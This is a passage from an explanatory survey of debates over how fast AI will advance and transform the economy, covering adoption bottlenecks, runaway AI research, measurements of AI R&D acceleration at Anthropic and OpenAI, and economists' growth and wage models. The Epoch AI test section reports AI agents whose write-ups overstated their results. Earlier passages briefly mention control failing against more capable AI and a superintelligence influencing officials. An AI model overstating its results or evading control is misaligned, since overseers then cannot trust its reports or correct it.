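Alexander replied on behalf of the AI 2027 team in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. He first objected that the essay had looked for slow adoption among the most cautious users, such as hospitals and courts, when the boldest users will determine how fast AI spreads. A hospital that buys a sepsis tool holds long meetings, pays millions and trains its staff, but a doctor can just open ChatGPT. He cited a study in which 76 percent of doctors said they used ChatGPT for clinical decisions.

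Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which about 12 percent of doctors used AI for help with a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 percent the year before. The two surveys evidently measured different things, and each side can keep finding figures that support it until both agree on what to count.

Alexander also argued that AI 2027 depends mainly on adoption by AI companies, the government and the military. AI companies face little regulation and can use a new model as soon as it works. If they automate their own research, the share of work hours that other people spend using AI has little effect on how fast capabilities grow. He thinks a superintelligence could then help remove other barriers, for example by influencing officials to cut red tape.

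On learning from experience, Alexander pointed out that teenagers learn to drive in a few months. He concluded that self-driving cars took decades because current AI needs far more data than people do, and saw no reason for this to stay true. A reader who had taught people to ride motorcycles doubted the example. He said learners lean and steer correctly without instruction, which suggests that they already have much of the skill from evolution and are only applying it to a new machine.

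Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that AI research would be automated gradually, with no single moment when self-improvement arrives. Alexander agreed, but said that a gradual curve can still be extremely steep, like the face of Mount Everest. He also rejected their view that superintelligence is incoherent. He thinks one mind can be clearly more intelligent than another, just as a jumbo jet is clearly bigger than a person, even though nobody can say exactly whether a long, thin snake is.

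On safety, Alexander accepted control as a way to gain time while AI is near human level, but he did not expect it to work against something much more capable. A good password stops ordinary criminals but not a determined intelligence service, which can bypass the computer. He also doubted that companies would always test AI on minor tasks before trusting it with important ones. In 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI updated its chatbot Grok, which then publicly called itself "MechaHitler" for hours.

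The two sides also disagree about how to treat a risk that may turn out to be zero. Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment speculative in this sense, and compare it with an asteroid that had about a 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth until better measurements settled the question. Alexander answered that uncertainty is no reason to act as if the risk were zero. In early 2020, people who waited for proof that the new coronavirus would spread worldwide lost time they needed. He seems right, but his point doesn't help estimate how large the AI risk is.

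### The reply about cruxes

In their September 2025 guide, Narayanan and Kapoor declined to answer Alexander point by point and said he had misidentified their crux, the question whose answer would change their minds about the larger disagreement. They wrote that AI self-improvement was a crux for him but not for them, because of bottlenecks outside the laboratory.

They gave an example of the two sides talking past each other. Alexander had argued that evolution on the African savannah was unlikely to have given humans the best possible abilities, but their essay had explicitly rejected the idea that biology sets the limit. They think people get better at most tasks mainly by improving their training and tools, including AI, so better AI also makes people more capable. Alexander's argument does miss that point, but theirs assumes that a person using AI will keep outperforming the AI alone.

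According to a footnote in the same guide, its whole thesis might be wrong, and this is more likely if someone achieves recursive self-improvement. Self-improvement is therefore at least partly a crux for the guide's position too.

The guide also leaves some of Alexander's best points unanswered. It discusses how doctors and ordinary users adopt AI but does not cover AI companies using it for their own research, which faces few of the usual obstacles to diffusion. It states that control is fairly easy without showing that the methods would work on an AI more capable than its supervisors. The original essay explicitly leaves out military AI, although the military is one of the three adopters that matter most in AI 2027.

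### AI as a social technology

In May 2026 the Knight Institute published a third position, *AI as Social Technology*, by the political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi. Farrell and Shalizi (2026) compare large language models with markets and bureaucracies. They define a social technology as a systematic means of reorganising relationships among people.

Farrell and Shalizi's central idea is coarse-graining, which means replacing something complicated with a simpler summary that people can use. For example, a baker who sees that the price of flour has risen can buy less without knowing anything about the harvest. Bureaucracies summarise people's lives in categories and statistics. A language model, in their account, summarises an enormous body of text and connects its users indirectly with the people who wrote it. All these summaries lose information. Training improves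 a model's average performance but makes it less accurate in rare cases, so people with unusual circumstances may get worse answers, possibly with no sign that they are worse.

The two reject the idea of a coming singularity, a sudden break after which machines far surpass people. They say that if the word means a disorienting transformation that nobody can predict, then the singularity began with the Industrial Revolution and is still going on, with AI as its latest stage.

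In *Understanding AI as a social technology*, an essay in his newsletter Programmable Mutter, Farrell explains slow diffusion differently from Narayanan and Kapoor. He argues that new technologies take so long to spread because people fight over which changes should happen and who should benefit. He adds that Narayanan and Kapoor, as computer scientists, have few specific arguments about what the social consequences will be.

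If Farrell is right, the pace of adoption depends on who wins these fights, so it need not be slow everywhere. A government that wants AI in its offices can override staff who object. Farrell and Shalizi write that claims about artificial general intelligence seem to have influenced the Trump administration's sweeping cuts to the federal bureaucracy. If so, the expectation of powerful AI changed institutions before AI had spread through them.

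Their account is less useful for judging the takeover story. They call it a category error to see large models as agents in the making. But knowing that a model's abilities came from human writing isn't enough to predict what it can do once a company gives it tools and lets it act on its own. Their comparison with markets is also of limited comfort, since they stress that markets and bureaucracies can crush people without any intent.

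### The exception for a discontinuity

Narayanan restated the thesis in his Seoul keynote in July 2026, saying the framework was correct and useful "unless and until there is some future discontinuity". He gave recursive self-improvement as an example of what might cause one. The September 2025 guide had gone further, saying that the framework would hold even if AI began to improve itself, and that researchers were nowhere close to achieving this. By the keynote, Narayanan was taking the companies' plans seriously and thought self-improvement was achievable in the laboratory.

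He still did not expect it to have the consequences described in AI 2027. He argued that self-improvement, humanlike AI, AI that transforms the economy and superintelligence are separate things, though people often treat them as one, and that none of them implies any of the others. Self-improvement could mean only that a model proposes thousands of small changes to its own design, tests them automatically and keeps the ones that work, or it could mean replacing the creativity of the hundreds of thousands of people who do AI research. He expected the first kind to make models faster and more efficient, because a computer can check such gains, but not to produce humanlike creativity, which nobody knows how to measure well. He allowed some exceptions, such as solutions to problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, but these were in mathematics, where proofs can be checked.

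Narayanan also argued that today's models could transform the economy without another breakthrough, once people have dealt with reliability, regulation and fitting AI into existing systems. He expects that to take a couple of decades. If he is right, no country would win the economic benefits simply by reaching some capability first.

Because of this exception, the framework can't be used to show that AI 2027 is wrong. AI 2027 describes a discontinuity caused by self-improvement, and the framework applies only until one occurs. The history of electricity is good evidence about what happens when a technology improves without taking over its own development, but poor evidence about whether AI will take over its own. Narayanan has not conceded that such a discontinuity is likely, though. He even said in the same talk that nothing an AI company does in a laboratory will put everyone out of work,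 which is hard to reconcile with allowing for an exception at all.

He therefore argues against a fast takeoff on the grounds that outside bottlenecks would still hold back an AI that improves itself, and that such an AI would still lack the creativity of human researchers. He described his ideas about creativity as hypotheses that need testing. His team has begun to test AI's research ability by giving agents a few thousand dollars and a problem that human researchers have solved, but whose solution they have not yet published, then asking those researchers to judge the results. An agent that did well would undermine his claim about creativity, but would not settle whether outside bottlenecks would hold AI back.

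## Could AI transform the economy without runaway AI research?

Narayanan and Kapoor expect bottlenecks outside the laboratory to slow down both AI research and the economy. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett also doubt that there will be runaway AI research, but they still expect an enormous economic upheaval. In a 2025 Epoch AI article, *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, they argue that growth will come mainly from AI doing ordinary jobs of every kind, and only to a small extent from AI doing research. Like Hanson, they expect growth to accelerate across the whole economy at once, but they start from figures on where growth comes from now.

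### Where growth comes from

Between 1988 and 2022, American output per hour of work grew by about 1.9 percent a year. Private research and development (R&D) accounted for about 0.2 percentage points of that, and Erdil and Barnett estimate that public R&D added about as much. Together, private and public R&D made up roughly a fifth of the growth. About half came from workers having more machines and buildings. The rest came from sources such as better management and learning on the job.

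In the American economy, 10 percent more labour raises output by about 6 percent, probably around five times the effect of 10 percent more R&D. Even estimates from economists who attribute all productivity growth to R&D put its effect at only half of labour's. Employers also spend about 20 times as much on all labour as on research labour, so a company selling AI workers would have a far bigger market outside research.

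Erdil and Barnett also argue that by the time AI can do a researcher's whole job, it will be able to do most other jobs too. They judged that of 14 tasks medical scientists perform, only six need abstract reasoning alone. Of the five most important tasks, only one does. The others include handling toxic materials and preparing tissue samples.

This is weaker evidence about AI research, which people do almost entirely on computers. The share of growth that comes from R&D is also little evidence of how an AI company will use its best model. OpenBrain would want to stay ahead of its rivals even if research were a tiny part of the economy. Erdil and Barnett make a good case that most of the revenue will come from ordinary work, but to rule out the sequence in AI 2027, they also have to show that AI can't speed up AI research first.

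### An economy that can build its own workers

As in Hanson's em economy, factories could then produce labour as well as machines, here in the form of chips running AI. If output depends on labour with a weight of 0.6 and on capital with a weight of 0.4, doubling the machines alone raises output by only about 32 percent (2^0.4 = 1.32). Doubling both inputs doubles output, and people can invest part of the extra output in producing more of both.

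A larger economy also becomes more productive, for example because factories learn from making more of the same product, so growth would accelerate. Erdil and Barnett think it could become at least ten times as fast as today. The world economy now grows by about 3 percent a year, so this would mean at least 30 percent a year, or a doubling in less than three years. In the podcast interview *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu expected the economy to double every year or two, although they did not expect AGI before 2045. The two co-founded Mechanize, a startup that aims to automate all work, so they have a financial interest in this future.

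Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) describes a computer model of the same feedback. The model has three parts.

1. Investment pays for chips, datacenters and research on hardware and software. These add to "effective compute", which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms running on it.

2. Effective compute determines how much work AI can do. More of it for training lets AI perform a larger share of tasks, and more of it for running models supplies more digital workers for each task.

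3. Digital workers, human workers and capital produce the economy's output. People consume some of it and invest the rest, partly in more AI.

GATE includes software research in this loop, so it is not an argument against research feedback. But the research takes place in an economy where building capacity quickly is expensive, tasks that AI can't yet do may hold back the others, and land or natural resources may run short. Users set the strength of each obstacle, so the growth rate depends on their choices.

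GATE also simplifies some things in ways that could change the answer. By default, an imaginary planner with perfect foresight makes all the investment decisions. Real investors don't know how much computing power it will take to automate a job. An optional setting adds this uncertainty, which tends to reduce investment. The model also has no new kinds of task. It has no separate limit for data, which probably makes the simulated growth too fast, and it ignores productivity growth from sources other than AI, which makes the simulated growth too slow.

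### Erdil's twenty years

In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, Erdil (2025) gave a median estimate of about 20 years until AI can do all remote work, meaning every job a person could do from home. He thought there was a 30 percent chance of this happening within ten years.

In one argument, Erdil estimated that the world pays about $20 trillion a year in wages for remote work and asked when revenue from AI might reach that level, using the chipmaker Nvidia's revenue as a guide. If Nvidia's revenue kept growing at the same percentage rate, it would reach $20 trillion a year in seven or eight years. If it kept rising by the same number of dollars each quarter, as it had since early 2023, it would take centuries. Erdil expected something in between, because very fast growth usually slows. For example, internet companies' revenue doubled every year in the 1990s, but after inflation it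 has doubled at most twice since 2000.

AI revenue growth has not slowed yet. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculated that the revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in the first part of 2026. This is evidence against Erdil's dates but, if anything, supports his mechanism, since the money comes from customers using AI in their own work.

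Erdil's other argument is about computing power. He estimated that the human brain performs roughly 10^15 operations per second. At the end of 2024, all of Nvidia's datacenter chips together could perform about 4 × 10^21, equivalent to four million brains. If chips keep getting cheaper at the present rate, in 20 years $10 trillion a year would buy about ten times the computing power of all human brains. Erdil takes that as a natural point for AI work to overtake human work.

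Many people expect AI to need far less, because computers are so much faster than people at the tasks computers already do. Erdil replied that this advantage shrinks as tasks become more like the ones human brains evolved for. Computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic, about a thousand times faster at translation, and less than ten times faster at the kind of web research that AI agents do. But the brain comparison is very rough, and a few algorithmic improvements could move the date by years.

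### Why everyone would see it coming

In AI 2027, the decisive events happen inside one company over a few months, and the public learns about them from a leaked memo. In the broad-automation scenario, AI would put large numbers of people out of work, in one industry after another, before it brought explosive growth or rapid advances in medicine. Erdil and Barnett expect this to change public opinion profoundly. Voters and governments would have years, perhaps decades, to respond.

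A single project would also find it harder to get far ahead, because it would need more chips, the factories that make them, and electricity, all of which depend on thousands of other firms. But the AIs doing all this work might not be safe, and by the time growth took off, AI would be running much of the economy.

### A bottleneck in numbers

Erdil and Barnett's answer to the takeover story is that AI research needs more than researchers. It also needs computing power for experiments, and a company can't get that just by running more copies of an AI researcher. A simple formula, which economists use for many kinds of production, shows how much this could matter. Let research output be

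Y = (0.5L^p + 0.5K^p)^(1/p),

where L is research labour, K is computing power, and both start at 1. The number p describes how easily one can replace the other. Economists usually express this as the elasticity of substitution, which is 1/(1 − p). A low elasticity means that the two inputs need each other.

Suppose that AI multiplies research labour by ten while computing power stays the same.

| p | Elasticity of substitution | Output with 10 times the labour | Output with unlimited labour |
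|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 2 |
| −0.43 | 0.7 | 2.4 | 5 |
| 0 | 1 | 3.2 | no ceiling |
| 0.5 | 2 | 4.3 | no ceiling |

When p is −1, a million brilliant AI researchers would only double the output, because nearly all of them would be waiting for chips to run their experiments. When p is 0.5, more labour always helps, because researchers can make up for missing experiments by thinking harder. Much of the dispute about runaway research is over which value of p is closest to the truth.

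Nobody knows whether AI could transform the economy without runaway AI research. In American manufacturing, the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital is about 0.7. Erdil and Barnett argue that if the figure is similar for AI research, self-improvement would stop after less than a tenfold gain in software efficiency, but they concede that there is no good estimate for AI research. They also note that computing power for experiments and the efficiency of AI software have both been growing three- to fourfold a year. This fits their view, but the same pattern would appear if researchers had produced most of the efficiency gains and computing power had merely grown at the same time.

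Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure the elasticity directly in 2025, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. When they treated all computing power alike, labour and compute appeared to be substitutes, as in the bottom row. When they assumed that useful experiments must grow with the newest models, the same data suggested that progress requires both. So the answer depends on whether researchers can learn enough from small experiments. Erdil thinks they often can't, because many important improvements work only at large scale.

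### The condition for an intelligence explosion

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argued the other side in a 2025 report for Forethought, a research nonprofit. They asked what would happen if AI took over all AI software research while the number of chips stayed fixed. Better software would let the same chips run more AI researchers, which would improve the software further. But the easy improvements come first, so each new one takes more work.

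Whether AI research runs away depends on the returns to research, r, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. If r is above 1, the growing number of AI researchers outpaces the rising difficulty of research, and each doubling of efficiency comes sooner than the last, while an r below 1 means each doubling takes longer.

For example, suppose that the first doubling takes six months and that the number of AI researchers is proportional to software efficiency. If r is 2, each doubling takes about 71 percent as long as the previous one (2^(−1/2)), and infinitely many doublings would fit into 21 months. Something would have to stop the process before then, such as a physical limit on how efficient software can be. If r is 0.5, each doubling takes twice as long as the previous one, so the second takes a year and the third two years.

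Eth and Davidson concluded from past improvements in software that the feedback could well be strong enough for a runaway. Epoch AI had earlier reached a similar estimate, putting the odds of a runaway at about 50 percent if research needs only researchers' effort. The two sides therefore disagree less about r than about whether research also needs more chips. Erdil gave only about a 10 percent chance that, within the next decade, algorithmic progress would speed up tenfold for at least a few months while the stock of computing power no more than doubled.

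Davidson has argued that researchers short of chips could adapt by choosing experiments more carefully, stopping unpromising ones early and running smaller ones, and that more efficient algorithms would let them run more experiments on the same hardware. He also doubts that estimates from manufacturing apply, since a factory can't redesign its production process as freely as a research team can. These are good reasons to expect a weaker bottleneck than in a factory, but they don't show that it would stay weak through many doublings, when AI researchers would outnumber the available experiments by a growing margin.

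### Progress at Anthropic doubled

Until 2026, both sides had to rely mostly on analogies. Since then, some AI companies have published figures on their own research or let outsiders examine it.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic from August to October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. They concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times as fast. They guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the current acceleration.

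Scores on the main public measurement, an index that combines many tests, have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses of the data give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gives 1.4. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that the public models alone could be read as showing a single jump with Claude Mythos and no other change in speed. Scores from Anthropic's unreleased models make that reading much harder to defend.

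Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This is the strongest evidence so far against Erdil and Barnett's view of research. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including the analysis of bottlenecks, from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Outsiders therefore can't check the point on which the two sides disagree most.

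### How much faster the researchers must be working

Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* why doubling the speed of progress takes much more than doubling researchers' work. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in its assessment.

Models improve because companies use more computing power for training and find better methods. Suppose each used to contribute half of the progress. If only the methods speed up, they have to improve three times as fast for the total to double (0.5 + 3 × 0.5 = 2). Cotra uses a speed-up of two to three times for the methods. She assumes that labour and experiments are about equally important, as in the row where p is 0, so labour has to increase by the square of that speed-up, or four to nine times. Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Cotra's final guess is that Anthropic's researchers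 get about ten times as much done as they would without AI. In informal reports, Anthropic's staff put the figure at about 12 times.

The same arithmetic provides a rough test of how severe the bottleneck is. If p were −1 and computing power for experiments had followed its earlier trend, extra labour could not have made methods improve more than twice as fast. The most severe bottleneck in the table is therefore hard to reconcile with METR's main estimate, which requires methods to improve three times as fast. It could still fit the estimate of 1.4, which requires them to improve only 1.8 times as fast. An elasticity of 0.7 is compatible with either estimate, although a threefold speed-up would then take about 26 times the labour, a larger increase than Anthropic's staff have reported. Anthropic may also have moved chips from other uses to experiments, which would weaken the test.

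Cotra thinks the gains could compound very rapidly, and that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. But in her figures, ten times the labour only doubles the speed of progress, so returns diminish steeply. A runaway would require progress to keep getting faster after that, and one year of faster progress can't establish that it will.

Other measurements at Anthropic are less direct. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that the company's engineers contributed eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years, but said this almost certainly overstated the productivity gain. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argued that the increase still implied more than twice the research output per person, provided the new code was as good as the old. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagreed.

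METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) avoids the problem of counting lines of code by measuring progress on a set task. Participants had eight hours of working time to make a training script run faster, using one of two randomly assigned Claude models, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others did in eight, so they worked 1.8 times as fast. This was a small pilot on a single task, and AI helps most on tasks like this one that have a clear measure of success. But because the experiment compared two AI models, the gain comes on top of any speedup the older one already provided.

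### What AI researchers still can't do alone

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a much harder test, which Epoch AI ran in October 2026. Epoch AI asked AI agents to invent a training method as good as one in a recent paper by human researchers. In that method, a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. The agents had never seen the paper and could run experiments costing thousands of dollars. The best attempt achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain, and the agents' write-ups overstated their results.

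This result supports Erdil's claim that a researcher's whole job is hard to automate, but it covers only one problem. The takeover scenario also doesn't require AI to work alone from the start. An agent that can't invent a good method may still save many weeks of work for a person who can, and METR's figures suggest this is already happening.

OpenAI's figures show fast but uneven progress. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (OpenAI, November 2026) reported that agents working without help completed about 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours in October, up from 23 percent in March. The agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, points out that they failed at 75 percent of tasks that involved writing code for running finished models. If research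 needs all of these steps, the slowest ones will limit the whole process, as Narayanan argues about software engineering. But the doubling in seven months suggests that today's slowest steps may soon become faster.

According to an earlier report, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), by mid-August the company's research organisation was using 3.1 working days of agent time for every working day of human labour. People still set the priorities, and over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention. Researchers were running more experiments than ever, but OpenAI had also acquired much more computing power, so it is unclear from the increase alone whether the agents or the extra computing power mattered more.

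The same report contains some incidental evidence about chips. In August, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra models for security reasons, and the computing power used for one kind of training experiment on them fell by 59 percent in a week. Researchers quickly moved other models' experiments onto the freed chips, which made up for about 85 percent of the drop, so they evidently had plenty of experiments waiting. Erdil and Barnett would expect this in a laboratory where computing power is scarce, though it doesn't show how much faster the research would have gone with more of it.

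## What do economists' scenarios for advanced AI predict?

Economists who model advanced AI usually take the pace of AI progress as given and ask how it would affect output and wages. The answers differ enormously. In a 2026 survey, the median economist expected growth of about 3.5 percent a year by 2050 if AI outperforms people at most work, while in some models growth accelerates without limit once machines can do enough of the work. Much of the gap depends on how many tasks people would still have to do and how much the rest of the economy would rely on them.

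### Three scenarios for planners

In *Scenario Planning for an A(G)I Future* (Korinek, 2023), an article for the International Monetary Fund's magazine, the economist Anton Korinek asked policymakers to prepare for three futures.

1. In "business as usual", AI automates some cognitive work, and the people it displaces move into jobs that are on average more productive.

2. In the baseline scenario, AI learns to do all human work within 20 years.

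3. In the aggressive scenario, this takes five years.

The dates came from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, who guessed in May 2023 that AGI might arrive in five to 20 years. Korinek gave each scenario a probability of more than 10 percent. By October 2024, according to the slides of his talk *Labor Market Challenges in the Age of AI* (JVI, 2024), he had shortened the aggressive scenario to three to five years and still put all three above 10 percent. The 10 percent figures are minimums, so one scenario could be several times as likely as another.

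Korinek proposed planning for several scenarios because experts disagree too much for governments to rely on a single forecast. He wanted governments to test their tax systems and safety nets against each scenario, then track AI test scores, investment, adoption and labour statistics to see which scenario was coming true.

### Why wages can rise and then collapse

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, model the scenarios mathematically. They divide all work into very small tasks, such as adding up figures or reading the expression on a student's face, and rank the tasks by complexity, meaning how much computing power a machine would need to do them. People can do every task, while machines can do only those below a certain level of complexity, which keeps rising.

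New technologies have always created new jobs, but Korinek and Suh don't think this would protect workers indefinitely. In their view, a new job is a new combination of small, existing tasks. A prompt engineer, for instance, decides what a chatbot should produce, writes instructions, and reads and judges the result. Once machines can do each of these tasks, they can do the job too.

Automation raises wages by making the remaining human tasks more valuable as machines do more of the other work, but it also lowers them by crowding workers into fewer tasks. The table applies the model's formula to an economy with ten units of machinery for each unit of labour. It assumes an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.5, the value used in the paper's simulations.

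| Tasks that machines can do | Output | Wage |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 50% | 3.6 | 3.3 |
| 70% | 7.2 | 4.7 |
| 80% | 9.6 | 3.7 |
| 90% | 11.0 | 1.2 |
| 100% | 11.0 | 1.0 |

Output never falls, but the wage peaks when machines can do about 70 percent of tasks, then drops steeply and reaches its lowest level at about 91 percent. By then so few tasks need a person that some people have to do work that machines can also do, and a worker earns only as much as a unit of machinery.

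More machinery would keep wages higher for a while. With 20 units instead of ten, the wage at 90 percent automation would be 3.9 instead of 1.2, because labour would again be scarce relative to machines. Korinek and Suh therefore describe a race between automation and the building of new capital. Once machines can do everything, no amount of capital can keep wages up.

If complex tasks never run out, wages can rise forever, but only if automation isn't too fast. With the paper's main parameter values, wages grow fastest in the long run when machines take over a constant 9 percent of the remaining human tasks each year. Above 18 percent, wages collapse even though some human tasks always remain, because the economy can't build machines quickly enough to keep labour scarce.

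### Where the simulated dates come from

In the business-as-usual simulation, machines take over 1 percent of the remaining tasks each year, output grows by about 2 percent a year, and wages rise at a similar pace. In the 20-year scenario, wages rise slightly and then collapse before automation is complete. In the five-year scenario, they collapse after about three years. With the paper's starting values, wages end at roughly 36 percent of their initial level. Output in both scenarios eventually grows by 18 percent a year, doubling about every four years.

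Korinek and Suh also simulated a sudden burst of automation that leaves a long tail of harder tasks. Wages collapse at first but start to recover around the ninth year, when the economy has built enough capital to make labour scarce again.

The authors assumed that full automation would take 20 or five years and used the model to calculate what would follow, so none of these dates is a forecast of when AI will be able to do a job. The 18 percent growth rate also comes mostly from assumptions. In the model, a unit of capital produces 0.5 units of output a year. Subtracting 0.1 for wear and 0.04 for people's impatience, then dividing by 2 for their reluctance to put off consumption, gives 0.18. If a unit of capital produced only 0.3 units, growth would be 8 percent.

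Other changes to the model affect wages more than growth. Society might reserve some jobs, such as priest and judge, for people, and enough of these jobs could keep wages rising. A government could also hold automation back, though it would eventually give up almost all the output that full automation would have made possible. The fixed supply of land and minerals holds wages down. If these resources account for 10 percent of production, wages peak after about ten years even under business as usual.

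### Acemoglu's two-thirds of a percent

In *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, the economist Daron Acemoglu (2025) made a much lower estimate with much simpler arithmetic. He used Hulten's theorem, a standard result in economics. It implies that total factor productivity, which is output for a given amount of labour and capital, rises by roughly the share of the economy's tasks affected multiplied by the average cost saving on those tasks.

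1. About 19.9 percent of work is exposed to AI, meaning that AI could do it or substantially speed it up.

2. Firms will find it profitable to use AI for about 23 percent of that exposed work within ten years, which leaves 4.6 percent of all work (0.199 × 0.23).

3. In early experiments, AI tools saved an average of 27 percent of labour costs. Labour makes up a little over half of the total cost of the work, so the overall saving is about 14.4 percent.

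4. The gain in productivity is therefore about 0.66 percent over the whole decade (0.046 × 0.144), or less than 0.07 percentage points a year.

Acemoglu thought even this might be too high, because the experiments had tested AI on tasks that are easy to learn and have clear measures of success. He expected smaller savings on harder tasks, which reduced his estimate to 0.53 percent.

The faster scenarios mainly replace the 4.6 percent figure with a much larger share of work. In Korinek's AGI scenarios, AI can do all work within five or 20 years. But applying the same 14.4 percent saving to all work would raise productivity by only about 1.4 percent a year for a decade. Getting to 18 percent growth also requires assuming that machines can replace workers completely, so that the economy can keep expanding by building more machines. Acemoglu's formula leaves this process out because it measures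 a one-off saving.

Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel disputed some of Acemoglu's inputs and arrived at about 0.7 percentage points a year, ten times Acemoglu's figure, according to *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026). Acemoglu's figure is a reasonable estimate of what the AI tools of 2023 might be worth once firms had adopted them. It is poor evidence about AI that can do most jobs, because the cost savings it assumes come from experiments with tools that could not do most jobs.

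### Weak links

Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti, economists at Stanford, consider AI that does much work but not all of it. They treat tasks as links in a chain, where the weakest link limits the strength of the whole chain. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones points out that a desktop computer now has 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, yet nobody is 100 million times as productive. Someone still has to decide which matrix to invert, even though a computer can invert it almost instantly.

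Suppose AI became infinitely productive at tasks that make up a share s of the economy, while everything else stayed the same. Output would be multiplied by

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ)),

where σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Software is about 2 percent of the American economy, so with σ at 0.5, unlimited free software would raise output by only about 2 percent. Cognitive work might account for a third of the economy. Automating all of it would raise output by 50 percent with σ at 0.5, and by just under a fifth with σ at 0.3, the value Jones and Tonetti prefer. With σ at 0.75, output would more than triple.

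In their full model, automation also speeds up research, which leads to more automation. They ran it with two sets of assumptions. If AI continues the pattern of past automation, growth rises from 2 percent a year to only 2.5 percent by 2075. If the whole economy automates as quickly as the computer industry has, growth passes 6 percent by 2030, approaches 10 percent by 2040 and becomes infinite before 2060. Growth becomes infinite only if machines eventually take over every task. If people must always do 3 percent of tasks, growth eventually slows to 0.5 percent a year, the assumed rate at which people themselves improve.

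Jones and Tonetti estimate that if American businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950, 87 percent of their productivity growth up to 2023 would not have happened. But they identified the tasks that firms had automated each year by asking ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, a method they call "heroic", and they warn that their numbers may change.

Economists and people who expect explosive growth disagree most clearly about weak links, as Coey (2026) argues in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*. One critic expects growth of at least 30 percent by 2040, compared with 13 percent in the fastest scenario of a later version of Jones and Tonetti's model. In *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (Bayesian Investor, 2026), he argues that automation will come sooner than Jones and Tonetti assume, and that after 2030 the remaining limits will mostly be inputs such as energy.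 Caring for people with dementia might remain a human job, but building more robots and power plants doesn't depend on it.

This objection is serious because in the model every task goes into making a single product, so any task that machines can't do limits the whole economy's output. In a real economy, one part could grow very fast without the tasks that only people can do. Whether such a part could grow large depends on which tasks remain, and a model calibrated to past averages can't settle that.

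### What economists and forecasters expect

The most detailed survey of these questions is *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), from the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events. Between October 2025 and February 2026, the researchers surveyed 69 economists, 52 people working in AI companies or AI policy, 38 superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) and 401 members of the public. The survey took about eight hours on average, and only about 3 percent of the invited experts completed it. The researchers adjusted the economists' answers to match the invited group, but could not do the same for the smaller groups.

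The respondents gave probabilities for three levels of AI capability in 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a useful assistant that can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day. In the moderate one, it can do nearly all such jobs that take five days. In the rapid one, it outperforms people at most cognitive and physical tasks, and robots can help in any home or factory. On average, the economists gave the slow scenario a probability of 39 percent, the moderate one 47 percent and the rapid one 14 percent. Superforecasters gave the rapid scenario 13 percent, and the public gave it 18 percent.

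The economists then predicted how the American economy would change in each scenario. These are their median predictions for 2050. The growth figures for the slow and moderate scenarios come from Morningstar's *AI Isn't the Boom, or the Bust, Many Expect*.

| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual growth | 2.0% | 2.8% | 3.5% |
| Unemployment | 5% | 6% | 6% |
| Workers' share of income | 52% | 50% | 45% |
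| Work hours in which people use generative AI | 25% | 45% | 62% |

Without assuming any scenario, the economists expected growth of 2.5 percent. Even in the rapid scenario, their median is far below the 18 percent in Korinek and Suh's model. Other groups' medians were somewhat higher, at 4 percent for superforecasters, 4.5 percent for the public and 5.3 percent for the AI experts.

Unemployment hardly changes because it counts only people who are looking for work. A better measure is labour force participation, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one. The economists expected it to fall from about 62 percent to 59.2 percent in the slow scenario and 55 percent in the rapid one. Karger and colleagues attribute this gap of 4.2 percentage points, or roughly 10 million people, to AI.

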